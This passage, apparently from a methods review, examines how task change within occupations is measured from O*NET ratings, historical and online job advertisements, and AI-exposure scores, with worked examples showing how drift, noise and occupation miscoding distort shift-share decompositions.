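Scores for general activities such as "analyzing data" can miss changes in the specific tasks people do. O\*NET also lists these tasks for each occupation, typically around 20. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, compared the lists in release 22.3, from 2018, with those in release 27.0, from 2022, for occupations that they could match one to one. The lists were identical for 54% of these occupations, while 86% of the occupational categories themselves had stayed the same. The occupations with the largest changes included hand packers, team assemblers, dietitians, and advertising and promotions managers.

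Chen, Sun and Yuan treat the 46% as evidence that work changed while job titles stayed the same, and suggest that automation and new quality-control duties explain the changes for packers and assemblers. But O\*NET's update schedule could produce a very similar number. Between those two releases, it collected new task ratings for 100 occupations a year in four years and 80 in the fifth, or at most 480 of 923 occupations (52%). Most of the occupations with identical lists may be ones for which it collected no new ratings, in which case the 46% would reflect how many descriptions O\*NET revised more than how many occupations changed.

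The true share of occupations with some change in their tasks could then be higher than 46%. But one new task in a list of 20 is enough to count as "some change", and a list can change when the work has not. Before 2024, O\*NET kept a task if at least 10% of respondents said it was relevant to their job. With 20 respondents, that is two people, so one person's answer could add or remove a task. In release 29.0, O\*NET raised the threshold to 25%, which affected 466 tasks in 228 occupations that it had not otherwise re-rated. In release 28.3, it reworded tasks in 39 occupations to update the language about people with disabilities.

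Task lists can also change because the method of writing them changes. For release 29.3, O\*NET used an AI system and human experts to find tasks involving drones in 55 occupations. Drones may well have changed those jobs, but a new search method will also find tasks that the old one missed, including some that people had been doing for years.

To distinguish a change in work from a change in its description, a researcher would have to start with the occupations that O\*NET had re-surveyed, set aside tasks that were only reworded, and use the same relevance threshold for both dates. For tasks on both lists, the ratings of how many workers do them and how often are a better guide to change than the lists themselves.

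### From task frequencies to shares of work

Those frequency ratings have another use. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, turned them into estimates of how an occupation's work divides among its tasks. O\*NET first asks workers whether they do a task at all, and then asks those who do to choose one of seven frequencies. Bouquet and Sheffi give each answer a number of occurrences per year:

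| Answer | Occurrences per year |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

They multiply each number by the fraction of all workers who gave that answer, then add the results to get the task's expected occurrences per worker. They divide this sum by the total for all tasks in the occupation to get the task's share of work.

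An imaginary bank job has three tasks. Eighty percent of workers process deposits several times daily, half advise customers daily, and all write a report more than monthly. The expected yearly occurrences are 0.8 × 780 = 624 for deposits, 0.5 × 260 = 130 for advice and 24 for reports, a total of 778. The tasks' shares of that total are therefore 80%, 17% and 3%.

These figures can be read as shares of working time only if all the tasks take equally long to do once. If a deposit takes five minutes, a customer conversation half an hour and a report eight hours, the annual totals are 52, 65 and 192 hours, so reports take up 62% of the time and deposits 17%.

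Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method can give too little weight to rare, long tasks. To check how much this matters, they assumed that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They also argue that durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, whereas frequencies range from 1 to 2,080. That seems optimistic, since the durations of the report and the deposit above differ by a factor of 96 and neither task is unusual. Their check also lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor, though a quick word with a customer and a week-long negotiation might both be non-routine.

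The method still improves on counting every task equally, as many exposure scores do. Across 290 census occupations, the top three tasks accounted for an average of about 31% of the estimated work. With equal weights, three tasks would account for 16% in an occupation with 19 tasks, the median number.

Bouquet and Sheffi used a single release, so they did not measure change. A researcher could do so by applying their method to two ratings of the same occupation. This would require all the precautions that a panel of scores requires. The list of tasks would also have to be the same at both dates, because removing a task raises the share of every other task.

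Even then, the estimated shares might not change if a software engineer went from writing code for four hours a day to directing a model for 20 minutes a day, because the engineer could still answer "daily". Asking how long each task takes would fix this, but O\*NET doesn't collect that information.

O\*NET's *What's New?* reports that a future release will expand the work context items from 57 to 81 and cover electronic performance monitoring, remote work and digital collaboration. The current questionnaires leave out these features of modern jobs, so the new items will have no earlier values to compare with. Researchers will need a second round of answers before they can use them to measure change.

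## Reading task change from job advertisements

Old job advertisements can supply some of the earlier measurements that O\*NET lacks. Employers described the work in their own words at the time, and researchers can search those descriptions for tasks that no survey covered. New ads also appear every day, so researchers can look for changes within months. But employers write ads to attract applicants, and researchers have to turn that text into a measure of work.

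### From an advertisement to a decomposition

The first step is to collect the ads and separate them. Atalay and colleagues bought digitized text from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. The files did not mark which advertisements offered jobs or where one ended and the next began, so they wrote software to find and separate the job ads. It recovered 8.3 million of them but made some mistakes. On a page from April 10, 1960, for example, it attached part of an ad for a methods engineer to the ad before it.

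Each ad then needs an occupation code. Newspaper ads have only a job title, so Atalay and colleagues matched each title to the most similar one in O\*NET's lists, which do have codes. This gave codes to 7.8 million ads. To test the method, they applied it to recent online ads that already had codes. Its codes matched the existing ones 36% of the time at the six-digit level and 53% of the time at the broader four-digit level. That is far better than guessing among 840 detailed codes, but an occupation's average may still include many ads for other kinds of work.

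Next, the researchers look for words or statements that describe tasks and sort them into groups. Atalay and colleagues used Spitz-Oener's five groups. In a 1960 ad for a "transportation advertising supervisor", their software counted "advertising", "media" and "sales" as non-routine interactive tasks and "creating" as a non-routine analytical one. They measured each group by its mentions per 1,000 words of advertising, so the rate depends on how much else the employer writes. A 100-word ad with two analytical words has a rate of 20 per 1,000. If the employer adds 100 words about health insurance and holidays, the rate falls to 10, though the job is the same.

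An occupation's share of ads can differ greatly from its share of employment. The newspapers carried too many ads for sales and engineering jobs and too few for transport and production jobs. Atalay and colleagues therefore weighted each four-digit occupation by its share of full-time workers in the census, and used the ads only to measure its tasks and to divide it into more detailed occupations. The weights correct for how often an occupation appears in the ads, but not for which employers advertise. If only the most modern factories advertise for machinists, machinists' work will look more modern than it is, even after weighting.

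The last step is to put the task averages and weights into the shift-share formula. Wang and colleagues weight by shares of postings instead of shares of employment because they want to measure changes in hiring.

### Finding the tasks in the text

The simplest method is to count words from a fixed list. Anyone can inspect the list and repeat the count, but this method ignores context. Atalay and colleagues' list for non-routine manual tasks includes "accommodation", so an employer who offers disabled applicants "reasonable accommodation" would appear to want manual work. Changes in word choice also distort trends. Employers' use of "innovative" grew faster than their use of "creative", so a list with only one of these words would give the wrong trend for creative work.

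Word-similarity models reduce this second problem by learning from a large body of text which words appear near the same neighbors. "Nurse" and "RN", for example, often appear near "patient" and "care". Atalay and colleagues used such a model to add synonyms to their lists, and it matched the misprint "adverhslng" to "advertising". But words with the same neighbors do not always mean the same thing. "Media" counted as an interactive task only because the model placed it close to "advertising".

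A newer method matches whole sentences from job ads to task statements in O\*NET. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) applied it to 155 million online ads from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a nonprofit service that distributes job ads across the United States. A small language model first picks out the sentences that describe tasks. A second model represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and finds the closest of more than 20,000 O\*NET task statements. The researchers discard matches with a similarity below 0.90.

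They asked three large language models to judge samples of the results. From those judgments, they estimate that 85% of the matches they kept are correct, but that the method finds only 56% of the tasks it should. The models' judgments differed, with one accepting 73% of the matches with a similarity of exactly 0.90 and another accepting 52%. Missing nearly half the tasks may not distort a trend if the method misses the same fraction every year. But if employers start to phrase duties more like O\*NET does, the method will find more tasks even though the work has not changed.

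Wang and colleagues used one generative model to list three to ten tasks described in each ad, and another to classify each task as directly exposed to AI, indirectly exposed, or neither. A task is directly exposed if an off-the-shelf AI tool could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and indirectly exposed if this would require extra software built around the tool. Direct exposure counts as 1 and indirect exposure as 0.5. Tasks that require specialized skills get twice the weight of others.

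In one ad for a senior technical consultant, the first model found eight tasks, seven of them specialized, with a total weight of 15. Directly exposed tasks accounted for 11 of this and indirectly exposed tasks for 4, so the ad's score is (11 + 0.5 × 4) / 15, or 0.87. The same models and instructions apply to ads from every year, so scores can change only because the ads change, not because AI has become more capable.

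Unlike a word list, a generative model can use context, but the output depends on the choice of model and its instructions. For example, the instructions require at least three tasks from even a very short ad.

Most of the available checks compare occupations with one another. Atalay and colleagues found correlations, mostly of 0.40 to 0.65, between their occupation scores and O\*NET's ratings. Wang and colleagues report a high correlation between their occupational averages and an established exposure measure. These results show that the methods can distinguish accountants from carpenters, but not that they can detect a change in accountants' work. Researchers could test that by having people judge ads for the same occupation from different years, without knowing the dates, and comparing the trend in those judgments with the trend in the software's results. Atalay and colleagues tested it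 less directly, by checking whether their data reproduced changes documented in earlier case studies.

### American newspaper ads from 1950 to 2000

Atalay and colleagues found that employers mentioned analytical and interactive tasks more often over these 50 years, and routine tasks much less often. Most of the change occurred within occupations.

| Kind of task | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1950 | Mentions per 1,000 words, 2000 | Within share, six-digit occupations | Within share, job titles |
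|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | 2.77 | 5.88 | 87% | 83% |
| Non-routine interactive | 5.06 | 7.39 | 74% | 84% |
| Non-routine manual | 0.91 | 0.75 | 103% | 88% |
| Routine cognitive | 1.89 | 0.85 | 102% | 86% |
| Routine manual | 0.97 | 0.06 | 85% | 91% |

(The mentions come from the calculation for six-digit occupations.)

The overall figure of 88%, which is the same for occupations and job titles, is an average of these shares, with each kind of task weighted by the absolute value of its log change. Mentions of routine manual tasks fell by 94%, so these tasks have more than half the weight. The result does not depend on them, though, because the within share for six-digit occupations would be about 92% without them.

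The figures for job titles are less precise, partly because the titles changed so much. Nearly 40% of the titles that were the most common in their occupation in the 1950s had disappeared by the 1990s, including "Linotype operator" and "office boy". Jobs with newer titles tend to involve more analytical and interactive tasks and fewer routine ones, even within the same occupation. Some of the change within occupations therefore came from new kinds of jobs rather than changes to old ones.

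Machinists are the clearest example of a changing job. Employers rarely mentioned computer numerical control, in which a program guides the machine tool, before 1980, but mentioned it 0.8 times per 1,000 words in the 1980s and 1.7 times in the 1990s. Between those two decades, mentions of routine manual tasks in machinist ads fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000 words, while mentions of analytical tasks rose from 3.8 to 6.6. This fits an earlier case study of valve manufacturers, which found that computer-controlled machines reduced the need for routine manual work. The ads do not prove that the machines caused the change. Some employers may have used the space to ask for computer skills instead of listing manual duties that every machinist knew about.

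For cashiers, mentions of routine cognitive tasks fell from 4.3 per 1,000 words in the 1950s to 1.4 in the 1990s, as shops installed barcode scanners. In ads for real estate sales, mentions of interactive tasks barely changed over the same period, going from 11.2 to 11.1. This suggests that a general change in the style of ads doesn't explain all the changes in task mentions, since it should have affected real estate ads too.

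Five word counts still give a crude picture of a job. When Atalay and colleagues looked for the job title whose average ad most resembled a cashier's ad of the 1990s, they found "accountant". The match is misleading because the counts cover the kinds of task an employer mentions but not how difficult they are.

### How well the newspaper result holds up

Atalay and colleagues checked for several possible errors in measuring task change from ads. Average ad length had at most a weak trend, so employers were probably not diluting the task words with other text. Most of the change still occurred within job titles when they measured each kind of task as a share of all task mentions, which removes the effect of ad length. When they used only the original word list, without the synonyms, the share of the change that occurred within job titles rose from 88% to 96%.

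Another worry is that the kinds of employers and workers who used newspaper ads might have changed. Atalay and colleagues could not observe employers' decisions directly, so they looked at job seekers. In a national survey, trends in unemployed people's use of job ads did not differ by the tasks of their previous occupations. To see whether New York and Boston were unusual, they examined 7.6 million online ads from the 2010s. Ads in those two areas differed from ads elsewhere by at most 0.05 standard deviations on each kind of task. That is reassuring, but it does not establish that the two cities were typical in 1950.

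Ads also describe only jobs that employers are trying to fill, which may be more modern than the jobs people already hold. Atalay and colleagues therefore estimated the tasks of all existing jobs by combining ads from successive years. More than four-fifths of the change in tasks still occurred within job titles.

The researchers could not check whether employers had changed how much they exaggerate in job advertisements. A constant amount of exaggeration would not affect the trend, but if employers increasingly describe ordinary clerical work as "coordinating" and "planning", part of the measured shift toward interactive and analytical tasks is not real.

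The result may seem to conflict with the 2003 study by Autor, Levy and Murnane, which found large shifts in employment from routine to non-routine occupations. To check, Atalay and colleagues repeated part of that study using task scores from the newspaper advertisements. They ranked groups of workers, defined by industry, sex and education, by the tasks of their occupations, and tracked the average rank as employment shifted. The average rank for interactive tasks rose by 9.9 percentiles between 1960 and 2000, compared with 12.2 in the original study, which ended in 1998. For analytical tasks, it rose by 4.5, compared with 8.7.

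The newspaper data therefore also show substantial shifts between occupations, in addition to the changes within them. However, these data match the original study only loosely. Across the five kinds of task, the correlation between the changes in the two sources was 0.55, and routine cognitive tasks rose by 7.5 percentiles in the newspaper data but fell by 5.6 in the original study.

### Online ads since the arrival of generative AI

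Wang and colleagues took their ads from Lightcast, a company that gathers postings from more than 220,000 websites. The change they explain is small. Average exposure was 0.404 before the spread of ChatGPT and 0.389 afterward, on a scale from 0 to 1. From the third quarter of 2023, the overall split was 52% hiring shifts, 39.5% changed content and 8.5% interaction, as shares of all movement, but it differed by seniority:

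| Seniority in the ad | Hiring shifts | Changed content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

For senior jobs, employers mainly changed which positions they advertised. For junior jobs, they often changed the number of ads and the listed tasks together. In some categories, they advertised more jobs while the tasks became less exposed to AI, and in others they advertised fewer while the tasks became more exposed.

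The contrast between junior and senior jobs is less reliable than it looks. Lightcast labels an ad junior or senior only if it contains clear language about seniority, and counts all others as intermediate. About 87% of the ads are intermediate, so the comparison relies on the other 13%. Some categories are also very small. Wang and colleagues sampled 5% of the postings in each, so a category with the minimum of 20 would supply a single ad. Chance differences between ads could distort the split, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel when absolute sizes are added up.

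A fall in exposure may have causes other than AI. Hiring for senior jobs began to shift away from exposed work in the second quarter of 2022, two quarters before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues also cite Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that postings for highly exposed occupations started to fall around the time the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply. The content of comparable jobs changed later, from about the third quarter of 2023, when AI products for businesses were becoming available. That timing fits an effect of AI better, but Wang and colleagues do not treat it as proof.

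The scores also don't measure how people do a task. If a software company's engineers now get most of their code from a model, it may still advertise for someone to "develop web applications". The ad's exposure score would stay the same despite a large change in the work. A falling score might mean that employers have handed exposed tasks to AI and stopped listing them, or that, for unrelated reasons, they have added tasks such as meeting customers in person.

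### What employers leave out, and which employers advertise

Employers have little reason to list duties that every applicant expects. For example, O\*NET's survey found that firefighters' most important tasks are rescuing people from burning buildings and other dangerous places, putting on protective equipment, and assessing fires and reporting to superiors. But in firefighter ads from the National Labor Exchange, Meisenbacher and colleagues found that the most common task was "participate in firefighting efforts", followed by driving and operating fire vehicles and conducting wildland firefighting training. A task can therefore disappear from ads because it has become too obvious to mention, and a new task may get more attention in ads than its share of working time warrants.

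Software can also misclassify descriptions of the hiring process as job tasks. "Interview and hire applicants" was the tenth most common task for firefighters, presumably because the ads mentioned that candidates would be interviewed. If employers began to describe their hiring procedures in more detail, this error would look like growth in management work.

Job ads do not capture changes to jobs that nobody leaves. If a bank trains its tellers to give financial advice, it may not place an ad until one of them quits. Occupations with high turnover produce more ads, and a single ad may represent several vacancies or none. Online ads also over-represent large firms and highly educated workers. Reweighting by occupation reduces some of these problems, but it cannot show what tasks workers do at small firms that hire by word of mouth.

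Combining ads from different sources can also create misleading trends. In *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) pooled about 158,000 ads from 12 open datasets and one online service, and found more mentions of AI skills and fewer of routine tasks such as data entry after 2021. But some of the datasets contain only AI jobs, while others cover the general job market or aid organizations. If specialized datasets supply more of the later ads, the same trends would appear even if every employer kept using the same text. Popa and colleagues kept only the date and description of each ad, so they had no occupation codes to separate changes in what employers wrote from changes in the mix of sources.

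### Ads that AI helped to write

Employers can now use a language model to write job ads. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to estimate how common this was on LinkedIn. By October 2023, when their job data end, models had written or substantially modified about 3 to 4% of the ads. The share was roughly 5 to 10% among small firms, and 10 to 15% for some roles at small firms founded after 2015. The method also flagged up to 2% of small firms' text from before ChatGPT, so these estimates include some false positives. They are also three years old, and the true share has probably risen since.

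There is some evidence that the wording of ads changed at about the same time. Meisenbacher and colleagues calculated a standard readability score, which is higher for text with shorter sentences and words. The national average rose sharply in the months after November 2022. It rose earliest in the information sector, more slowly in education and health care, and least in public administration, roughly the order in which one would expect employers to adopt AI. A jump in the national average would be surprising if only 3 or 4% of ads had changed, so either Liang and colleagues' method misses a lot of AI-assisted text or something else contributed, such as a change in the mix of jobs.

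Neither study measured whether AI-written ads list different tasks. This matters for Wang and colleagues' results because the content of comparable jobs began to change in 2023, just as employers were starting to use AI for writing. As a rough calculation, suppose AI-written ads lowered average exposure by 0.005, a third of the total fall. If they made up 3% of all ads, they would have to score about 0.17 lower than other ads for the same jobs, a large difference when the average is 0.4. If they made up 25%, a difference of 0.02 would be enough. AI writing is therefore unlikely to explain the early part of the decline but could plausibly have contributed by 2025.

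Researchers could test this by having a language model rewrite a sample of ads from 2021 and then scoring both versions. Both versions advertise the same job, so any consistent difference in the scores would come from the writing.

### Public data from the National Labor Exchange

Most recent studies use Lightcast's data, which researchers have to license. The main public alternative is the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a partnership between an employers' association and the National Association of State Workforce Agencies (NASWA). It collects ads from more than 300,000 employers. NASWA's *2025 NLx Year in Review* (2026) reports that 13.8 million new jobs were added to the exchange in 2025.

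The two collections seem comparable in size. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite a University of Virginia study of one region, which found that Lightcast's predecessor had 24% more ads than the National Labor Exchange. But 29% of the predecessor's ads were duplicates, compared with 6% of the Exchange's. That leaves about 88 distinct ads in the predecessor's data for every 94 in the Exchange.

Researchers can use the Exchange's data at three levels:

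- **Individual ads.** Approved users can get current and historical postings through the NLx Research Hub, according to NASWA's *Real-Time Labor Market Information Available Through National Labor Exchange (NLx)*. The terms for government users, in the NLx Research Hub's *NLx Data Request*, allow them to share statistics and code but not the ads themselves.
- **Software.** Meisenbacher and colleagues have published their Job Ad Analysis Toolkit, which extracts tasks, occupation codes, skills and wages. Anyone can run it on other collections of ads.
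- **Monthly averages.** They have also built a dataset of tasks and other features by occupation, industry and state from 2015 to 2025. In October 2025 they said they would release it when their paper was published.

For the period before the internet, Atalay and colleagues offer free data by year for both occupations and job titles.

The monthly averages are the most convenient for studying change within occupations, but the Exchange upgraded its data systems in 2021. Before then, it recorded no new ads in some months and abnormally large numbers in others, which Meisenbacher and colleagues had to smooth out. They found that employers mentioned work scheduling much more often from 2021 and attribute this to the labor shortages of the time. That is plausible, but the increase needs confirmation from another source because it began in the same year as the new data system.

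Their results for software developers show that such detailed data can reveal changes in tasks but can also mislead. Managing people rose from 13.7% of the work activities in these ads in 2015 to 17.5% in 2025. The statement "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" went from outside the top ten tasks to 43.8% of all mentions of the top ten. Across all occupations, its share rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, while the share of very similar statements about assigning work to staff or employees hardly changed. Employers may have reorganized work around projects, as Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest, but this pattern could also mean that they started using the word "project" more often. Reading a sample of the matched sentences from 2015 and 2025 would be a good way to find out.

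## Separating real change from measurement error

The shift-share formula compares recorded scores, so any error in the scores or the occupation codes becomes part of the result. For example, if software companies started to write "project" more often, the formula would show a change in developers' tasks even if those tasks hadn't changed. The effect of the errors depends on whether they shift every occupation's score in the same direction, differ at random between occupations, or put workers in the wrong occupation.

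### When every score drifts

Suppose the last year's raters score every occupation 0.1 higher than the first year's raters would have for the same work. Each ΔAₒ rises by 0.1, and the within part also rises by 0.1 because the employment shares add up to 1. The between part doesn't change because it uses only first-year scores. The interaction changes by 0.1 × ΣΔWₒ, which is zero because gains and losses in employment share cancel. The drift in scoring therefore appears entirely in the within part, whichever year's weights the researcher uses.

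Changing the source of the scores can have a similar effect. Cavounidis and colleagues measured each occupation's use of five skills as shares that add up to 1. Their source changed from the DOT to O\*NET between 1983 and 1995.

| Skill | Within, 1971–1983 (DOT) | Within, 1983–1995 (DOT to O\*NET) | Within, 1995–2006 (O\*NET) | Between, 1983–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +0.002 | −0.044 | −0.018 | +0.005 |
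| Social | +0.013 | −0.014 | +0.052 | +0.009 |
| Routine cognitive | −0.019 | +0.035 | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Finger dexterity | +0.012 | −0.073 | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| Manual | −0.008 | +0.096 | −0.017 | −0.006 |

The measured use of manual skills within occupations rose by 0.096 between 1983 and 1995, but fell in the periods before and after. The between-occupation components for the same years look ordinary. Cavounidis and colleagues found this break in the pattern implausible and left the 1983 to 1995 change out of their analysis. Consoli and colleagues' series spans the same years.

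Comparing items on the same scale can help to rule out drift in how workers use it. In Freeman and colleagues' O\*NET panel, the within-occupation part of the change in importance was +0.235 for computer knowledge and −0.054 for mathematics. If drift had raised every rating by 0.1 points, the true figures would be +0.135 and −0.154, but the gap would still be 0.289. Drift common to all items therefore cannot explain why computer knowledge rose relative to mathematics.

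### When the errors are random

Random errors in different occupations mostly cancel in the average. In the earlier example of 100 equally large occupations with 30 respondents each, the standard error was 0.26 standard deviations for one occupation and 0.026 for the average. The errors cancel less when a few occupations employ a large share of workers. If ten of the 100 employ half of all workers and the other 90 share the rest equally, the standard error of the within part rises to 0.043.

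Noise in the scores of single occupations can make the occupations seem to converge when they have not. An occupation whose first score was too high by chance will probably score lower the next time, and one whose first score was too low will probably score higher.

Consoli and colleagues found convergence of this kind in the 2000s, when the most routine occupations moved furthest away from routine work. They concluded that non-routine tasks had spread to low- and middle-skill jobs. But the scores for 2000, which came from analysts, were unusually spread out, with a standard deviation on the routine index of 0.552, compared with 0.438 in 1990 and 0.363 in 2010. If only the 2000 scores had extra noise, that would produce convergence in the 2000s and none in the 1990s, which is what they found. Some of the convergence may still be real, since the spread was also smaller in 2010 than in 1990.

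When occupations were sorted into five groups by the index, 18% changed group in the 1980s, 56% in the 1990s and 48% in the 2000s. If the scores were random, about 80% would change group. The work in half of all occupations is unlikely to have changed that much in ten years, so this series is a poor guide to the history of any one occupation.

### When workers have the wrong code

Coding errors can create apparent change within occupations even if every worker describes his or her tasks perfectly and the error rate never changes.

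Suppose two occupations each employ half of all workers. Routine tasks take up 0.70 of working time in the first and 0.20 in the second, and neither figure changes. The first occupation then shrinks to 40% of employment. The average share of time spent on routine tasks falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and the whole change of −0.05 comes from employment shifting between occupations.

Now suppose that coders put 20% of the workers in each occupation into the other one, in both years.

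| | Share, first year | Routine time, first year | Share, last year | Routine time, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded to the first occupation | 50% | 0.600 | 44% | 0.564 |
| Coded to the second occupation | 50% | 0.300 | 56% | 0.271 |

In this example, nobody's tasks change, but miscoding makes 65% of the fall in average routine time appear to happen within occupations. In the first year, 40 of every 50 people coded to the first occupation belong there and spend 70% of their time on routine tasks. The other ten do not belong there and spend 20%, so the measured average is (40 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.20) / 50 = 0.60. By the last year, 32 belong and 12 do not, which lowers the average to 0.564. The measured change between occupations is 0.60 × −0.06 + 0.30 × 0.06 = −0.018. About −0.032 appears as change within occupations, and the interaction is negligible.

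The errors shrink the recorded shift in employment from 10 percentage points to 6 and the recorded gap in routine time from 0.50 to 0.30. If a fraction m of the workers in each occupation have the wrong code, the shift and the gap are each multiplied by 1 − 2m, so the between part is multiplied by (1 − 2m)². With 10% of workers miscoded, the between part is −0.032 and the within part is about −0.018, still more than a third of the total.

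The same errors have different effects in other kinds of data. In a survey, a worker supplies both the tasks and the job description that the coder uses. With an occupational database, the task scores may be right while the employment counts contain the errors. With job advertisements, the ads may have the wrong codes while the employment weights, which come from a census, are right. For 20% miscoding, the example gives:

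| Where the coding errors are | Within | Between | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.050 |
| Survey of workers | −0.032 | −0.018 | 0.000 | −0.050 |
| Employment counts only | 0 | −0.030 | 0 | −0.030 |
| Job ads only | −0.032 | −0.030 | +0.001 | −0.062 |

(The last row assumes that employers advertise in proportion to employment. It is 0.001 out because of rounding.)

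In the survey case, the false within-occupation part has the same sign as the true between-occupation part, so miscoding can't explain results in which the two have opposite signs. One such result is the European finding that work within occupations became more routine while there were fewer routine jobs. Miscoding would have made the within part there look too small. Miscoding of 20% also can't explain a within part several times as large as the between part, because in the example it creates a false within part less than twice as large.

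An error rate of 20% in occupation codes is realistic for some surveys. *Confused about Careers?* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025) estimated the rate for two American household surveys. Before a redesign, coders classified each person's job afresh at every interview. Afterwards, they kept the old code unless the person reported a new employer or new activities. By comparing the two periods, the researchers isolated false moves, where a person's code changed but their job did not. Each false move comes from two separate codings of the same job, so the table of false moves is the table of coding errors multiplied by itself, and its matrix square root gives the errors. This method requires that wrong codes balance, so that, for example, as many clerks are coded as managers as managers are coded as clerks.

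One study found that about 10% of workers had the wrong occupation code even with only 13 broad groups, and about 13% with a finer classification. Coders classified 94% of service workers correctly but only 79% of laborers. *Measuring and detecting errors in occupational coding* compared the codes in SHARE, a European survey of older people, with those from a specialized program. At the broadest level, 30% of the codes for current jobs differed, though some of those differences may be the program's mistakes.

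The two-occupation example probably overstates how much a given error rate distorts the results, because coders mostly confuse similar jobs. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues estimate that 5% of laborers are miscoded as machine operators but only 0.5% as managers. Swapping workers between two occupations with the same routine time would not affect the decomposition.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct some of the error. In the example, a recorded share of 44% must equal 0.8 times the true share plus 0.2 times the remaining share, so the true share is 40%. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues have published the data for correcting American records of moves between occupations in this way. The method assumes that errors depend only on a worker's true occupation. But a clerk who supervises colleagues is surely more likely than other clerks to be coded as a supervisor, so a correction for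 task data would leave some error.

Coding errors can also affect only some occupations. Britain's statistics office, ONS (2022), investigated a fault in how its surveys handled the information, beyond job title and industry, that some jobs need for a correct code. If a fault like this raised miscoding in the example from zero to 20% while employment stayed the same, routine time would seem to fall from 0.70 to 0.60 in one occupation and rise from 0.20 to 0.30 in the other. The overall average would not change, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

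### Why published within shares differ

| Study | Period | Source | Unit | Task measure | Weights | Within share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atalay and colleagues | 1950–2000 | US newspaper ads | Detailed occupations or job titles | Words per 1,000 | Employment | 88% |
| Cavounidis and colleagues | 1959–1983 | DOT | 192 to 318 occupations | Routine cognitive share of five skills | Employment | 63% |
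| Cavounidis and colleagues | 1995–2016 | O\*NET | 309 to 320 occupations | The same, from different items | Employment | 90% |
| Spitz-Oener | 1979–1999 | West German survey | Occupations | Activities from a list | Employment | Nearly all |
| Consoli and colleagues | 1980–2010 | DOT, then O\*NET | 322 occupations | Routine index | Hours worked | 37% |
| Fernández-Macías and colleagues | 1995–2015 | European survey | Occupation by industry | Repetitiveness | Employment | 170% |
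| Freeman and colleagues | 2005–2015 | O\*NET | 371 occupations | Degree of automation | Employment | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023–2025 | US online ads | Occupation by industry and seniority | Exposure to AI | Postings | 39.5% of all movement |
| Chen, Fang and colleagues | 2023–2026 | Chinese online ads | Occupations | Exposure to AI | Ads | −100% |

(The German result is as Atalay and colleagues describe it. Spitz-Oener's 36% is a share of the rise in education, so it does not belong in this column.)

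Some of the variation comes from the task measures. Ratings have a minimum and a maximum, so an occupation at either limit can't move past it. Consoli and colleagues had to raise 281 of 1,932 O\*NET scores to the bottom of the DOT's scale, so an occupation below that point in both years would show no change. Word counts have no upper limit, but they are more sensitive to fashions in writing. Consoli and colleagues think their own measure is better at detecting change in clerical and blue-collar jobs, and the newspaper measure is better for professional ones.

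Their index can also hide changes that single items would reveal. Because it is a ratio, it stays the same if all four scores in an occupation rise by 10%. This may partly explain why 37% is so much lower than the other results for existing jobs.

The two results from Cavounidis and colleagues show how much the choice of database can matter. The within part for routine cognitive skills shrank from −0.041 in the DOT years to −0.009 in the O\*NET years, but its share of the total change rose from 63% to 90% because the between part almost vanished. Employment may really have stopped moving away from routine occupations, but the between part could also have shrunk because O\*NET rates occupations as much more alike. The standard deviation for this skill was 0.051 in O\*NET in 1995, compared with 0.179 in the DOT in 1983. An employment shift changes the average less when occupations have similar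 ratings.

The within share also depends on the decade chosen, especially when the total change is small. In the newspaper data, the within share for routine manual tasks was 142% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, with a standard error of 67 percentage points for the 1990s figure. The 50-year figure of 85% is much more stable.

Online ads give low shares in both studies, probably because the mix of vacancies changes faster than the mix of existing jobs. Both studies also cover only a few years and measure exposure to AI, so these explanations are hard to separate. How finely occupations are divided seems to matter least in practice, because finer units hardly changed the result in either the newspaper or the Chinese data.

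Surveys, ratings and job advertisements have different weaknesses, but all three support the conclusion that tasks change enough within occupations that a fixed description can seriously mislead. The low-end figure of 37% for existing jobs also depends on the doubtful link between the DOT and O\*NET.

No single percentage holds in every case, and change within occupations does not always outweigh shifts between them. It does not for the routine index, for either set of online ads, or for social skills in the DOT years, when the within part was −0.005 and the between part was +0.037. The direction of change can also depend on the place. Interactive and social work grew within occupations in the American newspaper ads and in O\*NET, but European workers reported doing less of this work.

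### Checking a new estimate

A reader can test a new within share with six questions.

1. Did the researchers use the same question and answer choices in both periods, or the same software for both sets of ads? If the source changed, they should repeat the calculation without the years that span the change.
2. When did someone collect each score? Autor and Handel warn that the delay between updates differs among occupations in both the DOT and O\*NET, so the release date is not enough.
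3. Do other weights give a similar answer? Atalay and colleagues replaced employment shares with shares of vacancies, and their results did not change. Most of the change was also within job titles when they analyzed the *New York Times*'s classified ads and its larger display ads separately.
4. Does the result hold for finer units? Job titles are particularly useful because they come straight from the ad, so wrong occupation codes can't mix the tasks of two different titles.
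5. What happens to a placebo, meaning an item that should not change, such as how often roofers work outdoors? If it rises by 0.1 and the item of interest rises by 0.25, only about 0.15 is likely to be real, provided that both items drifted equally. Researchers should choose a placebo from the same questionnaire, with the same answer scale.
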